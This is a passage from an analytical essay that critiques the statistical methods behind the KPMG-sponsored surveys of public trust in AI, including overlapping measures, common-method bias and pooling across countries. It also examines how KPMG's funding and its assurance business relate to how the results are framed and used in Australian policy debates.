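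*r* = .62 + (.33 − *X*) / (2 × .62).

If the overlaps run in the expected direction, *X* is between 0 and about .11, so the correlation is between .80 and .89. The correlation between trust and perceived trustworthiness is about as high (.79, or .88 when corrected), and the team considers those two measures similar enough to merge into one outcome. By the same standard, the institutional pathway is almost similar enough to merge with them too, and its coefficient of .62 partly reflects people giving similar answers to similar questions.

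Merging the outcomes also makes it harder to tell what the institutional pathway predicts. Data from the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024 suggest that the pathway may predict beliefs about AI better than willingness to rely on it. Across these countries, changes in the perceived adequacy of safeguards correlate at .72 with changes in perceived trustworthiness, but only at .30 with changes in willingness to rely on AI. In South Korea, the rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on a 7-point scale while reliance stayed at 4.1. In Japan, the safeguards rating rose slightly while reliance dropped sharply. Seventeen countries with scores rounded to one decimal place provide limited evidence, but the difference is large enough that the team should run the model separately for each outcome.

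The average rating of safeguards in these countries was 4.0 in both years, so it can't explain why reliance fell, even if confidence in institutions affects trust.

The institutional pathway also combines people's views of the law with their confidence in organizations, including companies such as Google. Its single coefficient of .62 doesn't show how much each part contributes, though confidence in the organizations alone has a correlation of .54 with trust. A government that wants to raise trust would need to know which part people respond to.

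### Answers given in one sitting

When people answer all the questions in one sitting, their mood, their general liking for AI and their habits in using rating scales affect many of their answers. If a general liking for AI accounts for 20% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, the scores will correlate at √.2 × √.2 = .2, about the size of the coefficient for expected benefits.

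Structural equation modelling corrects for random error in single questions, but it doesn't remove this kind of bias, because it treats everything the questions share, including the bias, as real.

The bias may also make risks look less important than they are. People who tend to choose high answers will report more trust, more expected benefits and more concern about risks. This strengthens the apparent link between benefits and trust but hides some of the negative link between risks and trust. The small coefficient for risks (−.08) is therefore weak evidence that concern about risks has little effect on trust.

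### Forty-seven countries in one model

Gillespie and colleagues estimated the model on all respondents together, across countries and kinds of AI, so it mixes differences between people in the same country with differences between countries. In the country averages in their appendix, trust and the perceived adequacy of safeguards correlate at .91. Nigeria, India and China are near the top on both measures, and Finland, Canada and New Zealand are near the bottom. These countries also differ in many other ways that can contribute to the model's coefficient for safeguards, including economic growth, the make-up of the online panels and perhaps how people use rating scales.

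Most of the link between institutions and trust probably comes from differences within countries. If individual trust scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is typical for a scale like this, differences between countries account for only about a tenth of the variance in those scores. It would be easy to check whether the link holds within countries by subtracting each country's average from its respondents' scores, or by using a multilevel model, which estimates the two kinds of difference separately.

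The statistical notes to the 2025 report mention neither of these steps. They also report no test of measurement invariance, so a pooled coefficient may average relationships between concepts that people understand differently. The 2023 report states that the pathways held in all 17 countries, which suggests that their general direction is consistent, but they could still be much stronger in some countries than in others.

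Ignoring countries also makes some results look more certain than they are. The team reports that every relationship in the model is significant at p < .001. But whether someone lives in an emerging economy depends only on the country, so the survey has at most 47 independent observations for this variable, not 46,524. With 47 observations, a coefficient of .01 or .03 would be very unlikely to be significant at that level.

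### What replication adds

Gillespie and colleagues defend the model mainly on the grounds that it produced similar results in 2023 and 2025. They write that this "speaks to the robustness of the model", since the newer sample is larger and more diverse. The similarity makes chance an implausible explanation, and it shows that the ranking held after ChatGPT's release and the addition of 30 countries.

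But the same researchers used similar questions both times and again asked them all in one sitting. If the institutional questions overlap with the trust questions, they will overlap in every wave, and a bigger sample only measures the overlap more precisely. It also doesn't rule out reverse causation or shared answering habits. A replication would be much more informative if another team used its own questions and measured trust some weeks after the predictors.

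### Other studies rank the causes differently

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock and colleagues, 2011) combined correlational studies and experiments, and found that the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the largest effect on trust. The surroundings had a moderate effect, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. The review by Lockey and colleagues likewise includes several experiments in which people trusted AI less when it became less accurate. Early failures may damage trust more than later ones.

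Usefulness carries more weight in research on technology at work. In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2000), Venkatesh and Davis wrote that the standardized coefficient of perceived usefulness on intention to use a technology is typically around .6. The total for expected benefits in the KPMG model is about half that, at .32. Accepting AI in society isn't the same as intending to use a particular program, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

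These findings don't necessarily contradict the team's ranking, because a study can rank only the factors it includes. In a laboratory, people use one machine under the same laws, so its performance can vary but the institutions can't. The KPMG survey asks about broad categories such as healthcare AI, and nobody can rate the accuracy of a whole category from experience. People may well base their trust on institutions when they have no particular system to judge, and on performance once they have one. If so, the institutional pathway would matter less as people gain experience with AI.

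### How to test whether the pathways cause trust

The team already assigns respondents at random to one of four kinds of AI. It could also tell a random half of them that an independent body had audited the system, or that a new law covered it. Any difference in trust between the two halves would then be an effect of the information. Offering AI training to a random group would test the knowledge pathway. Without such a test, researchers can't distinguish people who trust AI because they took a course from people who took the course because they liked AI.

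Such experiments should also vary how good the system is and record whether people follow its advice. In a well-known study that Lockey and colleagues discuss, people who asked to use a copying machine were more likely to get their way if they gave a reason, even an empty one. A reassuring sentence about regulation might work in the same way, raising trust in bad systems as much as in good ones. Lockey and colleagues also call for field experiments and studies that follow the same systems over time, since people may behave differently in a self-driving car on a real road than in a safe simulator.

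Laws are harder to assign at random, but they take effect at different times in different places. If the team surveyed the same people before and after new rules took effect, and compared them with people in similar countries without such rules, it could see whether belief in the safeguards rises first and trust follows. The 2025 survey could provide a baseline for studying the EU's AI Act, but only for country averages, not for individuals.

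## Who uses the surveys and what KPMG's sponsorship means

Campaigners, journalists and KPMG itself use the surveys to argue about AI policy. KPMG also helps pay for the research, and it sells services that the results make attractive, including AI governance advice and assurance, in which an outside firm checks a client's AI systems and reports on them. There is no evidence that KPMG changed any result. Its interests are easier to see in the choice of questions and how people present the answers.

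### How the surveys enter policy debates

The surveys reach policymakers partly through KPMG's own lobbying. When the Australian Government asked for views on regulating AI in 2023, KPMG Australia replied with *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023). The submission repeatedly cites the 2023 survey, including its findings that 71% of people think AI needs regulation and 82% want to know more about AI. It concludes that the government should run an education campaign so that people "better understand AI, and therefore trust and accept it". In the survey, people who understand AI better also trust it more, but this correlation doesn't show that understanding causes trust.

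KPMG Australia also relied on survey answers when the government asked what changes might support assurance processes. It replied that "assurance mechanisms are shown to create trust in AI systems", citing the 75% of people who said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with such mechanisms in place. Those respondents were only predicting their own reactions. KPMG then suggested that Australia consider following the EU's draft AI Act, under which high-risk systems would need a conformity assessment, a formal check against legal requirements, before anyone could use them. It also recommended certification and auditing.

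Campaigners have overstated the results too. Just before Australia's 2025 federal election, the group Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard of which parties supported an AI safety institute and an AI Act. The accompanying press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reposted as *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cited the new survey to say that Australians' trust was at an "all-time low". The series began only in 2020, when Lockey and colleagues found that 31% of Australians were willing to trust AI in general and 27% were willing to trust specific applications. Across the five countries surveyed in 2021, including Australia, the share willing to trust AI rose from 28% that year to 37% in the 2025 survey. The team's matched questions do show that reliance on AI fell after 2022, but two measurements are too few to establish an all-time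 low.

Two of the Australian Government's main policy papers rely less on the surveys. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) says that low public trust "is slowing adoption by businesses and organisations". It gives no source for this claim, though Gillespie and Lockey's team has made a similar argument since 2020. It cites a different University of Queensland survey, by Saeri, Noetel and Graham, as evidence that the public expects governments to keep AI safe. None of the ten references in the department's *National AI Plan* (2025) is to a KPMG survey. The plan relies largely on existing laws and voluntary guidance rather than a new AI Act, despite the "clear public mandate" for regulation that Gillespie and colleagues describe.

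Journalists often hear about the results from KPMG staff. When the third survey came out, KPMG partner James Mabbott told iTnews that many Australians wanted an independent AI regulator. In the 2025 survey, Gillespie and colleagues asked who should regulate AI, and most people supported each of the five options. International law had the most support (76%) and a dedicated independent regulator had the least (64%), while 65% agreed that the AI industry should do it. Mentioning only the support for a regulator leaves out that about as many people accept a regulatory role for industry.

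Academic citations also need care, because papers that only mention the 46% figure in their introductions add no evidence for it, however many there are, as an independent replication would.

### Who pays and who does the work

KPMG's sponsorship began with a professorship at the University of Queensland. When the university announced the chair, KPMG Australia's chairman, Alison Kitchen, said the firm wanted to support research that would help businesses put ideas about trust into practice. Gillespie held the chair, and the partnership continued after she moved to the University of Melbourne. Her new post focuses on trust in AI and includes leading research with "industry partner KPMG Australia", according to the university's *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*.

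The reports disclose more about funding now than they did at the start.

| Report | Disclosed funding | KPMG's other roles |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No funding statement in the opening or closing pages | Five advisers, who are also five of the eight people listed as contacts |
| 2023 | An Australian Government grant and the KPMG Chair in Trust grant | Five advisers, including KPMG Australia's chairman, and a joint foreword to the summary |
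| 2025 | KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne | Members of an 18-person advisory group |

Readers of the 2020 report could still see the connection, because it gives Gillespie's title as "KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust". The University of Queensland named KPMG as a partner when it announced the 2021 survey.

The funding statements for 2023 and 2025 give no amounts. The 2023 government grant went to a University of Queensland AI research group, and the 2025 statement lists no government money. KPMG's share has therefore probably grown, although the University of Melbourne also contributed.

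Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted and reported the 2025 research independently. The team led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting, and asked the advisory group for feedback at various stages. Gillespie and colleagues describe the group as a mix of academics and industry experts but list its 18 members without their employers. At least four had been KPMG advisers on the 2023 report, and two others also appear in the credits for producing the 2025 report. The claim of independence would be easier to judge if they named the members' employers and explained which questions or passages changed after the group's feedback.

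The line between adviser and researcher was less clear in 2023. The summary of that year's report, by Gillespie and colleagues, cites five authors but lists only four University of Queensland researchers. The fifth author, A. Akbari, is apparently Ali Akbari, who was KPMG Australia's AI capability lead when he advised on the 2020 survey. At least one author therefore seems to have come from KPMG, and the summary says only that the university team "led" the work. An industry specialist may well have improved the report.

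### What KPMG stands to gain

KPMG sells assurance, so a survey that finds low trust in AI and strong support for assurance is useful to it. The 2020 report listed the KPMG staff responsible for AI and for innovation among its contacts, so a worried executive who read it could get in touch with a possible supplier.

KPMG also uses the results to promote its own record. In Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*, an article about the 2025 survey, KPMG Australia says it was the first organisation in the world to be certified by BSI, a certification company, under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. In Stockhead's *Australians less trusting of AI than most countries*, the firm's chief digital officer warns that many organisations are adopting AI without proper oversight. The article then reports the 83% who would trust AI more with assurances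 in place. The warning may be right, but KPMG earns money when companies act on it.

The university's name is also valuable. In advanced economies, Gillespie and colleagues found that 50% of people have high confidence in universities to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 23% for commercial organisations. A survey by KPMG alone with the same results would probably have attracted more suspicion.

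The survey's findings in favour of regulation don't prove that KPMG had no influence, since companies often pay consultants to help them comply with new rules. Results that are awkward for KPMG's clients are better evidence of independence. In 2020, for example, Lockey and colleagues reported that 76% of Australians thought commercial organisations innovate with AI for financial gain rather than to benefit society.

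### What the 83% means

Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people "would be more willing to trust an AI system" under each of eight conditions. The published 83% is the average of the eight results.

| Condition | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors the system's accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train employees in safe and responsible use | 84% |
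| Humans can correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures the system | 74% |

In KPMG's business, "assurance" usually means a check by an outside expert, but in the survey it also covers laws, staff training and the right to opt out. The survey's combined figure is that 83% of people want assurance. Of the eight items, the one closest to an audit has the lowest support, nine points below that figure. A sponsor that was shaping the results is unlikely to have ranked this item last. The combined figure could still help KPMG, because readers who take "assurance" to mean audits will overestimate support for them.

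Even the 74% figure needs careful reading, because "more willing" can mean a tiny change. Someone who moves from "completely unwilling" to "unwilling" could truthfully agree. The question also doesn't mention drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower services, and few people would object to a safeguard that has none.

Another problem is that people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010), Saris and colleagues found that people give better-quality answers when the choices fit the question. Seven of the eight conditions drew between 82% and 86% agreement, which suggests that many respondents were approving of safeguards in general. The lower figure for third-party assurance is more informative because people treated it differently. They may have doubted that the third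 party would be independent or not known what "assured" meant.

Still, the support can't come only from people who already trust AI. Even if everyone willing to trust AI (46% of respondents) agreed with the average condition, at least 37% of all respondents must have agreed without being willing to trust it. That is about two-thirds of the wary group. For third-party assurance, the same calculation gives about half.

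Experiments provide more direct evidence for KPMG's claim about assurance than the 83% does. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The study doesn't show whether people would notice a label in daily life or whether labelled systems would deserve the extra trust.

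The survey's list of conditions has changed. The examples in the 2020 report were ethics reviews, ethics certification, transparency standards and codes of conduct, most of which a consulting firm could help a client with. The 2025 list has more conditions about people's rights and the law, which makes it less favourable to KPMG's business. The rise from "more than 70%" in 2020 to 75% in 2023 and 83% in 2025 is therefore partly due to different questions.

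### How KPMG's summaries compare with the university's

KPMG's summaries are mostly faithful to the research. In the 2023 summary, Gillespie and colleagues explain that the 61% who are "wary" include ambivalent people, a distinction the University of Melbourne missed in its 2025 announcement. On its web page for Gillespie and colleagues' 2025 survey, KPMG credits the university team and directs readers to the full report for the methods. However, it refers to "representative research panels", when the quotas apply to the samples, not the panels.

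The strongest claims about assurance also appear in the researchers' own writing. In 2020, Lockey and colleagues wrote that organisations "can directly build trust" by adopting assurance mechanisms, and the 2023 summary has nearly the same sentence. KPMG Australia's statement that assurance creates trust therefore went only slightly further than what the university team had already published.

The framing of acceptance has changed as well. The 2023 summary reports that 67% of people have "low to moderate acceptance of AI", which sounds like bad news. The 2025 headline is that 72% accept it. About a third of people reported high acceptance in each survey, and the main difference is that the 2023 figure groups moderate acceptance with low, while the 2025 figure groups it with high. Either version could suit KPMG, which sells help with both adopting and controlling AI, so the change is weak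 evidence of a sponsor's influence, though it does show how much the framing can vary without altering any data.

### What research on sponsorship suggests

The best evidence that funding affects results comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of drugs and medical devices and found that manufacturers' studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference, so a competent method is not enough to rule out a sponsor's influence. The effect could be much smaller in the trust surveys because, unlike manufacturers' drug trials, they do not test the sponsor's own products or services.

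Influence over the choice of topic seems more relevant. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies from several fields and found that companies tend to steer research towards things they can sell. The trust surveys have asked about assurance, which KPMG sells, since 2020. None of the eight conditions in the 2025 list mentions compensation for people harmed by AI or inspections by a government agency. Academics with no sponsor might have chosen the same eight, since most match common principles for responsible AI. But even an honest analysis can only compare the options in the questionnaire.

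In AI research, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to influence science. The comparison is a warning about incentives, and treating it as evidence against any particular researcher would be unfair. Company money also makes some research possible. The 2025 survey must have been expensive and might not have happened on this scale without KPMG.

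Australia has a wider debate about companies' ties to universities. The Australia Institute's *Fossil fuel influence on universities* (2025) covers industry grants and sponsored research centres. James Guthrie, an emeritus professor, criticises consultants' work at the University of Wollongong and accuses the big four accounting firms, which include KPMG, of winning a contract and then relentlessly expanding it. Wollongong was paying consultants, whereas KPMG pays for research on trust. Neither criticism concerns Gillespie's team, and it is hard to find published criticism that names these surveys or the KPMG-funded chair.

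### How much the safeguards protect

Readers can take KPMG's interest into account only if they know it paid for the survey. The funding statement is near the front of the 2025 report, but a reader who sees only the 83% figure in a news story may never learn that.

University rules offer some protection against a sponsor that wants to suppress results. The University of Queensland's *Sensitive Research Statement* requires research agreements to protect academic freedom and bars funders from unreasonably delaying or limiting publication, except on reasonable commercial grounds. The university also refuses agreements where a researcher has an "unmanaged" conflict of interest, which implies that it accepts conflicts it considers managed. These rules mainly protect the analysis and its publication, and offer less protection against a researcher who, without any pressure, chooses questions that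 will interest the sponsor.

The 2025 report's open licence lets anyone share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes. This helps critics quote the report, but they can't check much because the licence doesn't cover the individual answers. The only download on the University of Melbourne's repository page for the study by Gillespie and colleagues is the report. The data, the full questionnaire and any analysis plan written before the fieldwork do not appear to be public. KPMG shares the copyright, so it can presumably use the report commercially more freely than its competitors can.

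The strongest reply on regulation is that other surveys also found public support for it. In *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people in the UK would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that 69% of Australians prefer strict rules when made to choose between strict and minimal ones. Making people choose avoids the problem of respondents agreeing with every statement, but Minderoo is a philanthropic foundation that campaigns for safe AI, so it has its own interest in the subject.

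*AI Adoption in Australia*, from Google's partnership with the Australian National University, also calls for transparent governance, along with consistent labelling and more training in AI skills. Google is a useful comparison with KPMG because it would itself have to follow many new AI rules. Studies paid for by an accounting firm are therefore not the only ones that recommend better governance.

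These surveys support the finding that people want rules for AI, but they offer much less evidence that people want private assurance. Someone who wants stricter laws may not want accounting firms to certify AI systems. The team could explore this in its existing data by reporting how people who want government regulation but have little confidence in companies answered the question about third-party assurance. A future survey could name the third party, for example a government agency, a university or an accounting firm, and show each version to a random group of respondents.
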